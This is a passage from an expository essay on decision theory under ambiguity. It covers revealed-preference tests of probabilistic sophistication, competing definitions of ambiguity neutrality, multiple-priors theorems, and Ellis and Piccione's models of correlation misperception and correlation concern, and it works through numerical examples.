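Epstein (2000), in *Are Probabilities Used in Markets?*, showed that purchases of securities can provide similar evidence. Suppose that for each state an agent can buy tickets that pay a dollar in that state and nothing otherwise. At some prices, they buy more tickets for state t than for state s, although the tickets for t cost more. They could have swapped the two quantities and spent the savings on extra tickets. If s were at least as likely as t, this would have given them a better lottery, as Echenique (2019) explains in *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*. So the agent must think t is more likely than s. If, at other prices, the tickets for s cost more and the agent buys more of them than of the tickets for t, they must think s is more likely than t, so no single probability measure is consistent with both purchases. The conclusion still holds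 if the two prices are equal in one of the cases.

An agent with two measures can fail this test. The agent in the earlier example can't decide whether three events A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 or of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Suppose their utility is the logarithm of the payoff, and they judge a portfolio by the lower of its two expected utilities. They spend $100 in each of two markets.

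| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price in the first market | $0.25 | $0.20 | $0.55 |
| Tickets bought | 120 | 100 | 91 |
| Price in the second market | $0.34 | $0.50 | $0.16 |
| Tickets bought | 88 | 100 | 125 |

In the first market, tickets for C are expensive, so the agent buys few of them. The measure that makes C likely then gives the lower expected utility, and under that measure A is more likely than B. The agent therefore buys more tickets for A than for B, although swapping the two quantities would save a dollar. In the second market, tickets for C are cheap, so the agent buys many. The other measure then gives the lower expected utility, and under it B is more likely than A. The agent therefore buys more tickets for B than for A, although tickets for B cost more.

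This agent could never fail the test if there were only two events. The choice between a portfolio and its swapped version would then depend only on which event has the higher minimum probability, and prices don't affect that. This limits what we can learn from the experiment by Echenique and colleagues, who gave the test to students in California and to a panel of American adults. Each question asked subjects to divide 100 tokens between two events, which concerned either a chip from a bag of unknown composition or the future path of a simulated share price. Most subjects passed Epstein's test, while the vast majority failed a test of expected utility with risk aversion. Echenique and colleagues say only that their subjects are "not inconsistent" with probabilistic sophistication, which is appropriate because an agent with several measures could also pass when each question has two events.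 However, judging portfolios by their lowest expected utility over a set of measures explained the purchases no better than expected utility did, and only one subject fitted that rule but not expected utility.

Passing the test does not prove that a probability measure exists, even when there are many states. Echenique reported in 2019 that no one had yet found a condition on purchases that holds exactly when an agent is probabilistically sophisticated. Purchases can still distinguish probabilistic sophistication from expected utility, since Echenique and Saito had constructed a set of purchases that fits the first but not the second.

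Bets on every possible event may not settle the matter either, unless we look at more than two comparisons at a time. Caradonna and Chambers (2024), in *Revealed Invariant Preference*, discuss a ranking of events with five states, which Kraft and colleagues devised in 1959. Adding the same event to both sides of a comparison never reverses it, so Ellsberg's pattern does not occur. But the ranking includes these four comparisons:

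- {1, 4} is less likely than {2, 3, 5}.
- {2, 3} is less likely than {1, 5}.
- {2, 5} is less likely than {3, 4}.
- {3, 5} is less likely than {2}.

States 1 and 4 appear once on each side of the list, and states 2, 3 and 5 appear twice on each side, so the probabilities on the two sides have the same total. But for a measure to fit the ranking, the total on the left must be smaller than the total on the right, so no measure fits. Caradonna and Chambers prove that we can always detect this problem by adding and subtracting states on both sides in this way and looking for a cycle. In the 1992 theorem, P6 rules out such rankings.

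### Who counts as neutral towards ambiguity?

Most people who choose the known urn seem to dislike ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that they do not reduce to a single probability. To define this dislike in general, we need to know what an agent without it would do. In the theory of risk, we can compare a risk-averse person with someone who cares only about average payoffs. Similarly, we can call an agent ambiguity averse if they are more averse to ambiguity than some neutral agent, meaning that whenever the neutral agent prefers an unambiguous act to some other act, the averse agent does too.

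Epstein (1999), in *A Definition of Uncertainty Aversion*, treats probabilistically sophisticated agents as neutral towards ambiguity. Ghirardato and Marinacci (1997; final version 2002), in *Ambiguity Made Precise*, treat only expected-utility maximisers as neutral.

Hugo's case shows the appeal of Epstein's choice. For small sums, he puts a value of 25 cents on a ticket that pays a dollar if a fair coin lands heads, and the same value on a ticket for tails. He knows the odds exactly, so it would be odd to say that ambiguity bothers him. But on Ghirardato and Marinacci's account, an ambiguity-averse agent treats an event as unambiguous only if the values of a dollar on the event and a dollar on its complement add up to a dollar. Hugo's values add up to 50 cents, so the toss of a fair coin counts as ambiguous for him. Ghirardato and Marinacci accept that their definition covers behaviour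 like Allais's, and suggest that some readers may prefer to call it "chance aversion".

Epstein also describes an agent who reverses the usual choices in Ellsberg's three-colour urn. This agent values a dollar bet on red at 1/12, on black or on yellow at 1/6, on "black or yellow" at 1/3, and on red together with either other colour at 1/2. The agent chooses the unknown chance every time, which looks like a taste for ambiguity. Ghirardato and Marinacci's definition still classifies the agent as ambiguity averse, because an expected-utility maximiser who thought the three colours equally likely would value every bet more highly. Ghirardato and Marinacci reply that the agent's values for red and for "black or yellow" add up to only 5/12, so the agent can't be treating red as an event with known odds.

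Their best example is an urn of black and red balls about which the agent knows nothing. The agent values a dollar bet on either colour at 25 cents, as Hugo does for a fair coin. A single measure that gives each colour probability one half, combined with the squaring rule, would reproduce these values, so the agent is neutral by Epstein's standard. But the values may well be so low partly because the agent knows nothing about the urn.

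Ghirardato and Marinacci also describe two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. The first has at least 40 balls of each colour, and the second has at least 10. An agent values a bet that pays a dollar on either colour at 40 cents for the first urn and 10 cents for the second. No single probability measure fits these values, because it would have to make all four bets equally likely to win, and the agent would then value them equally. But if we treat only sure payments as unambiguous, Epstein's standard classes this agent as ambiguity neutral. An agent is ambiguity averse by that standard if some probabilistically sophisticated agent values every act at least as highly, and a very optimistic one does. An agent is ambiguity loving if some probabilistically sophisticated agent values every act no more highly, and a very pessimistic one does. The agent meets both conditions and so counts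 as neutral.

These problems go away if the agent can also bet on a device with known odds. We can offer a choice between a dollar if a fair coin lands heads and a dollar if the ball is red. Someone like Hugo, who thinks the colours equally likely, is indifferent, while someone who dislikes ambiguity takes the coin. *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source* (2025) develops this approach and describes attitudes to ambiguity through matching probabilities. An event's matching probability is the known chance of winning that the agent finds just as good as a bet on the event. Hugo's matching probabilities for red and black are both 1/2, although he values each bet at only 25 cents.

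Ghirardato and Marinacci agree that probabilistic sophistication is the right standard when there are enough events with known odds. They object to assuming such events from the start, since many problems, including Ellsberg's three-colour urn, have too few. Epstein acknowledges that his definition depends on a list of unambiguous events fixed in advance. When known odds are available, his standard is better because it doesn't classify Hugo as someone who dislikes ambiguity. Without known odds, nobody can tell from the 25-cent values alone whether an agent is like Hugo or dislikes ambiguity.

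### Probabilities for some events only

An agent who makes Ellsberg's choices may still have probabilities for some events. Epstein and Zhang propose a way to identify these events from choices alone. To test an event T, they consider two other events that cannot occur together with T or with each other. The agent chooses between two acts that differ only in which of these two events carries the better prize. If changing the prize that both acts pay on T ever reverses the agent's preference, T is ambiguous. T is unambiguous only if both T and its complement pass this test.

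In the three-colour urn, yellow is ambiguous because changing the payoff on yellow switches the agent's preference from a prize on red to a prize on black. If the agent treats black and yellow alike, black is ambiguous for the same reason, while red is unambiguous because the agent remains indifferent between a prize on black and a prize on yellow whatever red pays. The agent can therefore have probabilities of 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow" but none for black alone or yellow alone. Epstein and Zhang note that their definition makes sense only for agents who satisfy P3. Kopylov notes that an earlier definition by Zhang also excludes Allais's choices among unambiguous acts, so the dispute about neutrality comes up here too.

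Probabilities assigned to some events can't always be extended to all events. Epstein reports an example by Marinacci with six states. Let the events {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {1, 5, 6} each have probability 1/6, and their complements 5/6. No two of these six events are disjoint unless they are complements, so the probabilities are consistent with additivity. But the first three events together cover all six states and their probabilities add up to only 1/2, so no probability measure on all the events can agree with them. This can't happen when an agent knows only the marginal distributions of several variables, because treating the variables as independent always gives a joint distribution with those marginals.

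Another possibility, developed by Chew and Sagi in *Small Worlds* (2008), is that the agent has probabilities for every source of uncertainty but treats the sources differently. In the two-bag problem, an agent might think orange and green equally likely in both bags, but value bets on bag A by their expected payoff and bets on bag B by Hugo's rule. A dollar on either colour is then worth 50 cents from bag A and 25 cents from bag B. Bets on each bag fit a measure, but comparisons between the bags also reflect a preference for one source over the other. On this view, the usual choices don't show that the agent lacks a probability for orange from bag B.

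### Choosing by several probabilities

Bellini, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Disappointment concordance and duet expectiles*, generalise the definition of probabilistic sophistication. An agent is n-probabilistically sophisticated if there are n probability measures such that the agent is indifferent between any two acts that give the same lottery under each measure. With n = 1, this is the indifference condition in Machina and Schmeidler's definition. The condition is weaker for larger n, because fewer pairs of acts give the same lottery under all the measures. An agent who judges acts by their lowest expected utility over n measures satisfies the condition. So does an investor who uses one measure to predict payoffs and another to calculate market prices, and who is indifferent between assets with the same predictions and the same price.

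Bellini and colleagues also give axioms that produce exactly two measures. The main one says that an agent dislikes combining two acts that disappoint in the same states, where an act disappoints if it pays less than the sure amount that the agent thinks it is worth. If X is the payoff of an act, its value is the number y that solves

α E_P[max(X − y, 0)] = (1 − α) E_Q[max(y − X, 0)].

The left side is the average gain over y under the measure P, and the right side is the average shortfall under the measure Q. The weight α is at most 1/2, so shortfalls count at least as much as gains.

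Such an agent can choose bets I and IV from Ellsberg's three-colour urn. Suppose P gives red, black and yellow probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, Q gives them 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and α is 1/4. Bet I is worth about $14 and bet II is worth $10, while bet III is worth about $36 and bet IV is worth $40. But a bet on yellow alone is worth about $17, so the agent prefers yellow to red, whereas most people avoid both unknown colours. Changing α or the unknown chances would not fix this, because as long as P and Q both give red a probability of 1/3, the formula never makes a bet on red better than both a bet on black and a bet on yellow.

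## Why does doubt about how variables are related rule out a single probability?

In Ellsberg's examples, the agent doesn't know what an urn contains. Doubt about how variables are related can lead to the same kind of choices, even if the agent knows the probabilities of each variable's values.

Suppose someone is about to toss two coins. The agent is sure that each coin is fair, but suspects that a hidden mechanism links them, and has no idea whether it would make them land alike or differently. The agent can win $100 by betting on the first coin or on whether the two coins match. As with the eggs, a single number r, the probability that both coins land heads, determines the joint distribution.

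| Bet | Both heads | Only first heads | Only second heads | Both tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | r | 1/2 − r | 1/2 − r | r |
| First coin heads | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| First coin tails | $0 | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Same | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Different | $0 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

The agent may prefer betting on the first coin, whether on heads or tails, to betting on "same" or "different", because the first coin offers a known even chance. But "same" has probability 2r and "different" has probability 1 − 2r. For the agent to prefer the first coin to both bets, these probabilities would both have to be below 1/2, which is impossible because they add up to 1.

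These choices violate P4* in the same way as the usual choices in Ellsberg's two-bag example. The first coin corresponds to bag A, and "same" and "different" correspond to the colours in bag B.

An agent can avoid the conflict by treating the coins as independent, which sets r at 1/4. Ellis (2021) notes in *Correlation Concern* that this distribution maximises entropy among those with the right marginals, so it assumes as little as possible about the relation. The agent could also assign probabilities to the possible links. For example, if they think the coins are equally likely to always match or never match, "same" has a probability of 1/2. Either way, the agent has a single value of r, and no single value makes the first coin better than both "same" and "different".

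### When several priors act like one

An agent who keeps a set of priors and judges each bet by its worst case can prefer to bet on the first coin. If r ranges from 0.15 to 0.35, the probabilities of "same" and "different" both range from 0.3 to 0.7. The lowest probability of winning is therefore 0.3 for a bet on either, compared with 0.5 for a bet on the first coin.

But some agents with a set of priors are still probabilistically sophisticated. *Probabilistically Sophisticated Multiple Priors* (Grant and Kajii, 2005) shows that rules like Hugo's are also worst-case rules. Hugo's set contains every measure that gives each event at least the square of the probability he assigns to it. For a fair coin, these measures give heads a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, so the lowest expected value of a bet that pays a dollar on heads is 25 cents, the same value his squaring rule gives.

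Hugo's priors disagree about every event that is neither certain nor impossible. The priors of the agent with the linked coins disagree about "same" but agree that each coin is fair. Marinacci (2002), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Multiple Priors*, proved that if all the priors in a set give even one event the same probability, strictly between 0 and 1, an agent who chooses by the worst case can be probabilistically sophisticated only if the set has just one member, which makes the agent an expected-utility maximiser.

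To see why, suppose such an agent is probabilistically sophisticated, with a measure P. Let A be the event on which the priors agree, and let a be the probability they give it. We can assume P(A) ≤ 1/2, since otherwise we can use A's complement. Let winning a bet have utility 1 and losing it have utility 0. The last two steps below follow Strzalecki's *Probabilistic Sophistication and Variational Preferences* (2011).

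1. The agent values a bet on A at a and a bet against A at 1 − a. Suppose P makes another event E exactly as likely as A. Bets on and against E then give the same lotteries as bets on and against A, so they have the same values. The lowest probability that any prior gives E is therefore a, and the lowest that any gives its complement is 1 − a. So every prior gives E exactly a.
2. Take two events F and F′ that cannot occur together and that P makes equally likely, but less likely than A. Find a third event H, separate from both, such that "F or H" and "F′ or H" are each as likely as A. By step 1, every prior gives both of these the probability a. Subtracting the probability of H shows that every prior makes F and F′ equally likely.
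3. Divide the states into n events that P makes equally likely. For large n, every prior must give each of them 1/n. As n grows, this leaves only one possible probability for any event, which is the one P gives it. Every prior is therefore equal to P.

The theorem requires the priors to be convex-ranged, so there must be infinitely many states. The set of priors must also be convex and closed in a suitable sense. With only four states, P could give them probabilities of 1/15, 2/15, 4/15 and 8/15. No two different acts would then have the same lottery, so a definition that only requires indifference between acts with the same lottery would rule out no preferences. Adding a finely divided roulette wheel to the coin problem would satisfy the convex-range condition, but the bets on the coins don't need the wheel because they have only two prizes and dominance is enough to produce the contradiction.

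Marinacci's result also covers agents who give weight α to the lowest expected utility and 1 − α to the highest, unless α is 1/2. With equal weights, the linked-coin agent would value a bet on "same" at half of 0.3 plus half of 0.7, or 0.5. That is the same value as for a bet on the first coin, so these bets would not reveal the doubt.

Marinacci considered it a mild assumption that the priors agree on the probability of some event. Grant and Kajii object that this assumption excludes the widely used epsilon-contamination model. In that model, the agent has a measure P but doesn't fully trust it, so they give weight ε to an act's worst outcome and 1 − ε to its expected utility under P. If ε is 0.1 and Allais's prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, gambles A and B are worth 1 and 0.981, while C and D are worth 0.099 and 0.18. The agent makes Allais's choices but is still probabilistically sophisticated,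 because they value an act only by the lottery it gives under P.

This objection is weak when the doubt is only about how variables are related, because an agent who knows the chances of each variable satisfies Marinacci's assumption. The epsilon-contamination agent also distrusts the probabilities of the single coins. If P makes the coins fair and independent, and winning and losing have utilities of 1 and 0, this agent values all four bets in the table at 0.45. An agent who prefers to bet on the first coin trusts that coin's odds more than the odds of "same" and "different".

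Strzalecki extended the result to variational preferences, which Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini had introduced. Instead of either admitting or excluding a measure, the agent gives each measure p a penalty c(p), which is higher for less plausible measures, and values an act f at

V(f) = min over p of [expected utility of f under p + c(p)].

A penalty of zero for some measures and infinity for all others gives the worst-case rule. Strzalecki requires only that measures with the same penalty assign the same intermediate probability to some event, which can differ from one penalty to another. A probabilistically sophisticated agent must then maximise expected utility, provided that utility is unbounded and the measures' probabilities add up over infinite sequences of events as well as finite ones. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilistic sophistication, second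 order stochastic dominance, and uncertainty aversion*, find the same tension in the broader class of uncertainty-averse preferences.

Strzalecki also shows how to tell from an agent's choices whether the priors agree on an event. For agents who use the worst-case rule, they agree exactly when, among bets on that event, mixing two equally good bets with a third always leaves them equally good. Hugo fails this test even for a fair coin. He is indifferent between a dollar on heads and 25 cents for certain. If we halve both and add 50 cents on tails, the heads bet becomes 50 cents for certain, but the other option is still worth only 25 cents to him. The main exceptions to the theorem fail the test for every event. They include rules like Hugo's and the "multiplier preferences" of Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, in which a measure's penalty grows with its distance from one reference measure.

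### Two scales for one temperature

Investors rarely bet directly on whether two things will happen together, but how assets move together affects the value of a portfolio. In *Correlation Misperception in Choice*, Ellis and Piccione (2016) compare an index fund that tracks the S&P 500 with a portfolio of the same 500 stocks in the same proportions. Without transaction costs, the two always pay the same. An investor who doesn't see the connection between the fund and the stocks, and is unsure how the stocks move together, may still prefer the fund.

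Ellis and Piccione also give a simpler example, about tomorrow's high temperature. The bet b_C pays $100 if the temperature is below 30 degrees Celsius, and the bet b_F pays $100 if it is at least 86 degrees Fahrenheit. Since 30°C is 86°F, exactly one bet will pay, so holding both gives $100 for certain. But an agent who doesn't know how to convert between the scales may think both bets could fail, and so prefer $100 in cash to holding both.

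Ellis adds a choice between two other options that always pay the same as each other. The first is a single bet, b, which wins $100 below 30°C and loses $100 otherwise. The second combines b_C with a short position in b_F, which requires the agent to pay $100 if the temperature is at least 86°F. The agent may prefer b because it doesn't require converting between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ellis considers it reasonable to prefer the cash in the earlier choice and b in this one.

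A spread-averse agent with one joint distribution can't have both preferences. Suppose the agent assigns probability a to b_C paying and 1 − a to b_F paying. If r is the probability that both bets pay, then the probability that neither pays is 1 − a − (1 − a) + r = r.

| | Both pay | Only b_C pays | Only b_F pays | Neither pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | r | a − r | 1 − a − r | r |
| b_C and b_F | $200 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
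| b_C and a short position in b_F | $0 | $100 | −$100 | $0 |

The proof has three steps:

1. If r were zero, holding both bets would give $100 for certain, and the agent would be indifferent between that and the cash. They prefer the cash, so r is positive.
2. With the short position, the agent wins $100 with probability a − r, loses $100 with probability 1 − a − r, and gets nothing with probability 2r. The single bet b wins $100 with probability a and loses $100 with probability 1 − a.
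3. We can turn the lottery with the short position into b by splitting the 2r chance of nothing into an r chance of winning $100 and an r chance of losing $100. This is a mean-preserving spread, so the agent must prefer the short position to b.

Ellis makes this point about expected utility, but the proof requires only spread aversion, so it applies to Hugo when his utility is proportional to money. If a is 0.5 and r is 0.1, he values b_C and b_F together at $82, so he prefers the $100. He values b_C with the short position at −$48 and b at −$50, so he prefers the short position.

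The proof also relies on the probabilities of b_C and b_F summing to one. Without this premise, one joint distribution can produce both preferences. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility with the utility function 600x − x², which is concave and increases up to $300. They think that both bets pay with probability 0.20, only b_C with probability 0.40, only b_F with probability 0.27, and neither with probability 0.13.

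| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| $100 in cash | 50,000 |
| b_C and b_F | 49,500 |
| b | 2,000 |
| b_C and a short position in b_F | 1,100 |

This agent prefers both the cash and b. They give b_C a probability of 0.60 and b_F a probability of 0.47, which add up to 1.07. The short position loses them $100 with probability 0.47, while b loses $100 with probability 0.40. Their probabilities for single bets are enough to explain why they prefer b, so we don't need to assume any doubt about the relation.

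Ellis and Piccione support the premise with an axiom called simple monotonicity, which says that an agent is indifferent between two single assets if they pay the same in every state. For example, the agent must be indifferent between b_C and a bet that pays $100 below 86°F. It follows that b_F has a probability of 1 − a. We can test this by offering the agent a choice between the two bets. The agent with quadratic utility gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.53, and would therefore fail the test.

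### One joint distribution that may be wrong

In Savage's theory, "b_C and b_F" and "$100 for certain" are the same act because they have the same outcome in every state, so an agent can't prefer one to the other. Ellis and Piccione therefore let the agent choose between portfolios, which are lists of assets, rather than between acts. A portfolio pays the sum of what its assets pay, and the states determine which combinations of payoffs are actually possible. The agent can also compare lotteries that give different portfolios with known odds.

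The usual monotonicity axiom requires the agent to like one portfolio at least as much as another if it pays at least as much in every state. Someone who prefers the cash to b_C and b_F violates it. Ellis and Piccione replace it with weak monotonicity, which applies only when one portfolio pays at least as much as the other under every conceivable combination of asset payoffs. The agent treats a combination as conceivable if each asset could take its payoff on its own, even if the assets could never take those payoffs together.

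For b_C and b_F, the conceivable totals are $0, $100 and $200, so the axiom allows the agent to prefer either the two bets or $100 in cash. But it doesn't allow the agent to prefer a sure $49 together with a sure $50 to a sure $100, because no belief about how the payments are related could justify that. For the same reason, adding $100 in cash to b_C and b_F can't make the portfolio worse.

Three of their other axioms are standard. The agent can rank all the options consistently, and the ranking has no jumps. Under the independence axiom, if the agent prefers p to q, they also prefer a lottery that gives p or some third option r to one that gives q or r with the same odds. Ellis and Piccione prove that an agent satisfies these axioms and weak monotonicity exactly when they maximise expected utility with one probability measure π on an enlarged set of states. Each enlarged state contains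 a separate copy of the original state for every asset. In the temperature example, it lists one temperature for b_C and another for b_F, and the two need not match. The agent values the two bets together at

u(200) π(both pay) + u(100) π(exactly one pays) + u(0) π(neither pays).

An agent who knew the conversion would give "exactly one pays" a probability of 1. An agent who doesn't know it may give positive probability to "both pay" and "neither pays", even though these outcomes are impossible.

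Assets often don't need separate copies of the original state. An agent who can't convert between temperature scales still knows that a bet on "below 30°C" and a bet on "at least 30°C" can't both pay. Ellis and Piccione group such assets into "understanding classes", and all the assets in a class share one copy. Classes can overlap. If the agent knows that 0°C is 32°F but can't convert other temperatures, bets on whether it will freeze belong to both the Celsius and Fahrenheit classes.

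We can infer the classes from the agent's choices if each class has enough different assets. For most utility functions, we can also infer π. One exception is a risk-neutral agent, who values a portfolio at the sum of its parts' expected payoffs, so beliefs about how the parts are related don't affect that value. Ellis points out that starting with pairs of temperatures as the states instead would require the agent to rank bets on impossible events, such as a temperature above 0°C and below 32°F.

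### Being wrong and being in doubt

The agent in Ellis and Piccione's model may be badly wrong about how assets are related but never considers that possibility. Their opening example comes from Michael Lewis's *The Big Short*, in which bond traders at Morgan Stanley fail to see that the correlation among certain subprime mortgage bonds is 100% rather than 30%. One of the bank's traders lost more than $9 billion.

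To see how such a mistake affects prices, suppose a bank pools two loans that each pay $50 with probability 0.9. It sells a senior claim to the first $50 the pool pays and a junior claim to anything above that. The loans always default together, but a risk-neutral trader believes they are independent.

| Claim | True expected payoff | Trader's value |
|---|---|---|
| Senior | $45.00 | $49.50 |
| Junior | $45.00 | $40.50 |
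| Whole pool | $90.00 | $90.00 |

The trader values the whole pool correctly but pays too much for the senior claim and too little for the junior one. Ellis and Piccione find the same pattern in their model and note that another trader who understood the correlation could profit by selling the senior claim short and buying the junior one.

A single wrong belief often leads to errors in opposite directions like this. In the temperature example, the spread-averse agent with a positive r overestimates the risk of holding b_C and b_F together. But they also underestimate the risk of holding b_C with a short position in b_F, so they would be happy to take the short position. An agent who doubts their own understanding may avoid both portfolios.

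The two kinds of agent also differ in how they value a random choice between portfolios. In an example from Ellis and Piccione, assets A and B each win $1 if some event occurs and lose $1 otherwise, while C does the reverse. The agent knows that B and C always cancel out, but doesn't understand how A is related to either. If A and B pay the same, holding A with B wins or loses $2, and holding A with C pays nothing. If A and B pay opposite amounts, holding A with B pays nothing, and holding A with C wins or loses $2.

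Suppose the agent finds A with B as good as A with C, and a fair coin toss will decide which they get. Whatever the relation between A and B, they have an even chance of holding a portfolio that pays nothing or one that wins or loses $2. Someone who worries about the relation may prefer the coin toss to choosing a portfolio, because it protects them from picking the wrong one. The independence axiom rules out this preference, since it implies that a mixture of two equally good options is as good as either. Ellis and Piccione acknowledge that an agent who satisfies the axiom, as theirs does, is unsophisticated about their own misunderstanding.

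Ellis weakens the independence axiom to allow a preference for such mixtures, so the agent may have several joint distributions with the same marginals. Under the full axiom, the agent has only one joint distribution, as in the earlier model. In Ellis's framework, then, agents who satisfy the full axiom may have wrong beliefs, but only agents who violate it can also doubt their beliefs.

The enlarged states include the possibility that both temperature bets pay or that neither does, but they still do not give the doubting agent a single probability measure. The proof about the temperature bets uses these states. If r is zero, a spread-averse agent must be indifferent between the cash and the two bets, and if r is positive, they must prefer the short position to b. No value of r fits an agent who prefers the cash to the two bets and b to the short position.

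Adding more detail to the states doesn't help either. If each state also specified the conversion formula, and so which Celsius temperature matches 86°F, the agent could give every possible formula a probability. But averaging over the formulas would again give a single probability that both bets pay, and the same proof would apply.

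## What rule of choice allows for such doubt?

An agent whose choices fit no single joint distribution can still follow a definite rule. In *Correlation Concern* (circulated in 2021, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2025), Ellis proposes that the agent considers several joint distributions and judges each portfolio by the one that makes it look worst.

In a 2020 talk, Ellis used mortgage-backed securities to explain when this rule fits better than his earlier model with Piccione, in which the agent has one joint distribution and never doubts it. Before 2007, banks turned more than $600 billion of mortgages a year into securities, and buyers didn't realise they were unsure how the loans were related. After 2008, buyers knew the loans were related but not how closely, and issuance fell below $20 billion a year. Issuance also fell for other reasons, so these figures illustrate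 the distinction but don't test the rule.

### The rule applied to the temperature bets

Let Π be the agent's set of priors over the enlarged states, in which each asset has its own copy of the original state. The value of a portfolio of assets a₁, …, aₙ is

V(a₁, …, aₙ) = min over π in Π of E_π[u(a₁ + … + aₙ)],

where E_π is the expected value under π. The priors may disagree about how assets are related, but not about any asset taken alone. For some measure μ over the original states, every asset a and every π in Π must satisfy

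E_π[u(a)] = E_μ[u(a)].

The minimum therefore does not affect the value of a single asset. To value a lottery over portfolios, the agent averages the portfolios' expected utilities under each prior and takes the lowest average.

In the example of the two temperature bets, suppose that u(x) = √(x + 100), that b_C and b_F each pay with probability 1/2, and that the agent thinks r, the probability that both pay, could be anything from 0 to 1/4. The correct value is r = 0, while r = 1/4 would make the bets independent.

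| Option | Expected utility for a given r | Worst r | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 in cash | 14.14 | – | 14.14 |
| b_C and b_F | 14.14 − 0.96r | 1/4 | 13.90 |
| b | 7.07 | – | 7.07 |
| b_C and a short position in b_F | 7.07 + 5.86r | 0 | 7.07 |

The agent prefers the cash to the two bets, as in Ellis's story. But they are indifferent between b and the short position, whereas in the story they strictly prefer b. A different range for r would not produce that strict preference. As we saw, b is a mean-preserving spread of the short position whenever r is above zero, and the two give the same lottery when r is zero. No joint distribution makes the short position worse than b for a spread-averse agent, so the short position's worst case can't be worse than b's. A strict preference for b has to come from something else, such as doubt about the chance that b_F pays, but the rule excludes that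 doubt.

Indifference is still enough to rule out a single joint distribution. A strict preference for the cash requires r above zero, which would make the short position worth more than b.

The rule can produce two strict preferences when the true relation lies inside the agent's range rather than at its edge. Suppose two independent stocks will each be worth $100 or nothing with equal probability. One fund pays the sum of their values, and another pays the value of the first minus the value of the second. An investor knows the odds for each fund, but thinks the probability that both stocks pay could be anything from 0.15 to 0.35. With the same utility function, the first fund is worth 13.90, but buying both stocks is worth 13.80, because the investor worries that they will rise and fall together. The second fund is worth 8.54, but buying the first stock and shorting the second is worth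 7.95, because the investor worries that they will move in opposite directions. An investor who was sure that the probability of both stocks paying was some single number other than 1/4 would prefer the fund in one case and the stocks in the other.

### The axioms

Four of the five axioms are familiar: a consistent ranking, no jumps, weak monotonicity, and simple monotonicity, which applies the usual monotonicity axiom only to single assets.

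The fifth axiom, Negative Uncorrelated Independence, weakens the independence axiom. Take any lotteries p, q and s over portfolios, and suppose that q gives only single assets. If p ≽ q, then for any α above 0 and up to 1,

αp + (1 − α)s ≽ αq + (1 − α)s.

The full axiom would require this for every q. Under the restriction, if an agent likes a portfolio at least as much as a single asset, mixing both with the same third option can't reverse the preference. But if the agent prefers the single asset, mixing may reverse the preference.

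The temperature bets illustrate each case. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets the option they choose or the portfolio with the short position.

| Option chosen | Value on its own | Value with the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| $93 in cash | 13.89 | 10.48 |
| b_C and b_F | 13.90 | 10.61 |
| $95 in cash | 13.96 | 10.52 |

The agent prefers the two bets to $93 with or without the coin, as the axiom requires. They prefer $95 to the two bets, but the coin reverses this preference, which the axiom allows and full independence forbids. The reversal happens because a high r is bad for holding both bets, while a low r is bad for the short position. When a coin decides between these portfolios, no single r is the worst case for both, so each partly protects the agent against the risk in the other, which cash does not do.

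Ellis gives a further reason for the axiom. A single asset has an advantage over a portfolio because the agent can value it without thinking about how assets are related. If the agent still prefers a portfolio, the portfolio must be attractive enough to outweigh that advantage. Once a third portfolio is mixed into both options, the agent has to think about relations either way. The single asset loses its advantage, so the agent has no new reason to switch to it. This reasoning is more persuasive as a description of someone who dislikes thinking about relations than as a requirement of rationality.

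Ellis's first theorem says that an agent satisfies the five axioms exactly when their choices follow the worst-case rule for some u, μ and Π. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. The fifth axiom implies full independence for lotteries over single assets. The agent therefore maximises expected utility when choosing among these, which gives u and μ.
2. Every lottery over portfolios is exactly as good as some lottery over sure payments. The expected utility of those payments becomes the value of the lottery over portfolios.
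3. If we mix a portfolio with a single asset, the value of the mixture is the average of their values. If we mix two portfolios, the value is at least the average, and it may be higher.
4. A function with these properties is the minimum of a set of expected values. Itzhak Gilboa and Schmeidler had proved a result of this kind in 1989, when they gave the first axioms for the worst-case rule. Ellis adapts their argument so that all the priors agree about single assets.

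### Recovering the set of priors from choices

The set of priors in this theorem may not be unique. The enlarged state space has a separate copy of the state for every asset, which gives it so many dimensions that different sets of priors can lead to the same choices. To get a unique set, Ellis uses the understanding classes from his work with Piccione.

A group of assets is rich if it contains an asset for every possible pattern of payoffs across the original states. Ellis assumes that every asset belongs to some rich group that the agent understands. The agent then has correct beliefs about how assets within such a group are related, and can be unsure only about how assets in different groups are related.

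Under this assumption, choices determine the classes and μ completely, and u except for its zero point and unit. If u isn't a polynomial, they also determine Π, apart from averages of priors already in the set, since adding these never changes a minimum. This condition excludes risk-neutral agents, whose utility is a polynomial of degree one, and also agents with quadratic utility, whose choices depend on how pairs of assets are related but not on how three are related.

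To see why, imagine three fair coins from three different classes. Under one prior, the coins are independent. Under another, the first two are independent, and the third lands heads exactly when they match. Any two coins are independent under both priors, but the chance of three heads is 1/8 under the first and 1/4 under the second. Suppose each head pays a dollar. The average total is then $1.50 and the average of its square is 3 under both priors. An agent with quadratic utility would give the three bets together the same value under both, so we could not tell from their choices which prior they have. A polynomial of higher degree has the same problem with larger groups of assets, but the square-root function used above does not.

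### Two kinds of cautious agent

In one special case of the rule, the agent dislikes complexity, meaning that they find a single asset at least as good as any portfolio that never pays more than it. Ellis proves that, if there are finitely many understanding classes and u is not a polynomial, an agent who follows the rule dislikes complexity exactly when the true relation is one of their priors. The agent in the temperature example dislikes complexity because their range for r includes zero. But an agent can be unsure without disliking complexity. If the range were 0.05 to 0.25, the short position would be worth 7.36, and the agent would prefer it to b even though the two always pay the same.

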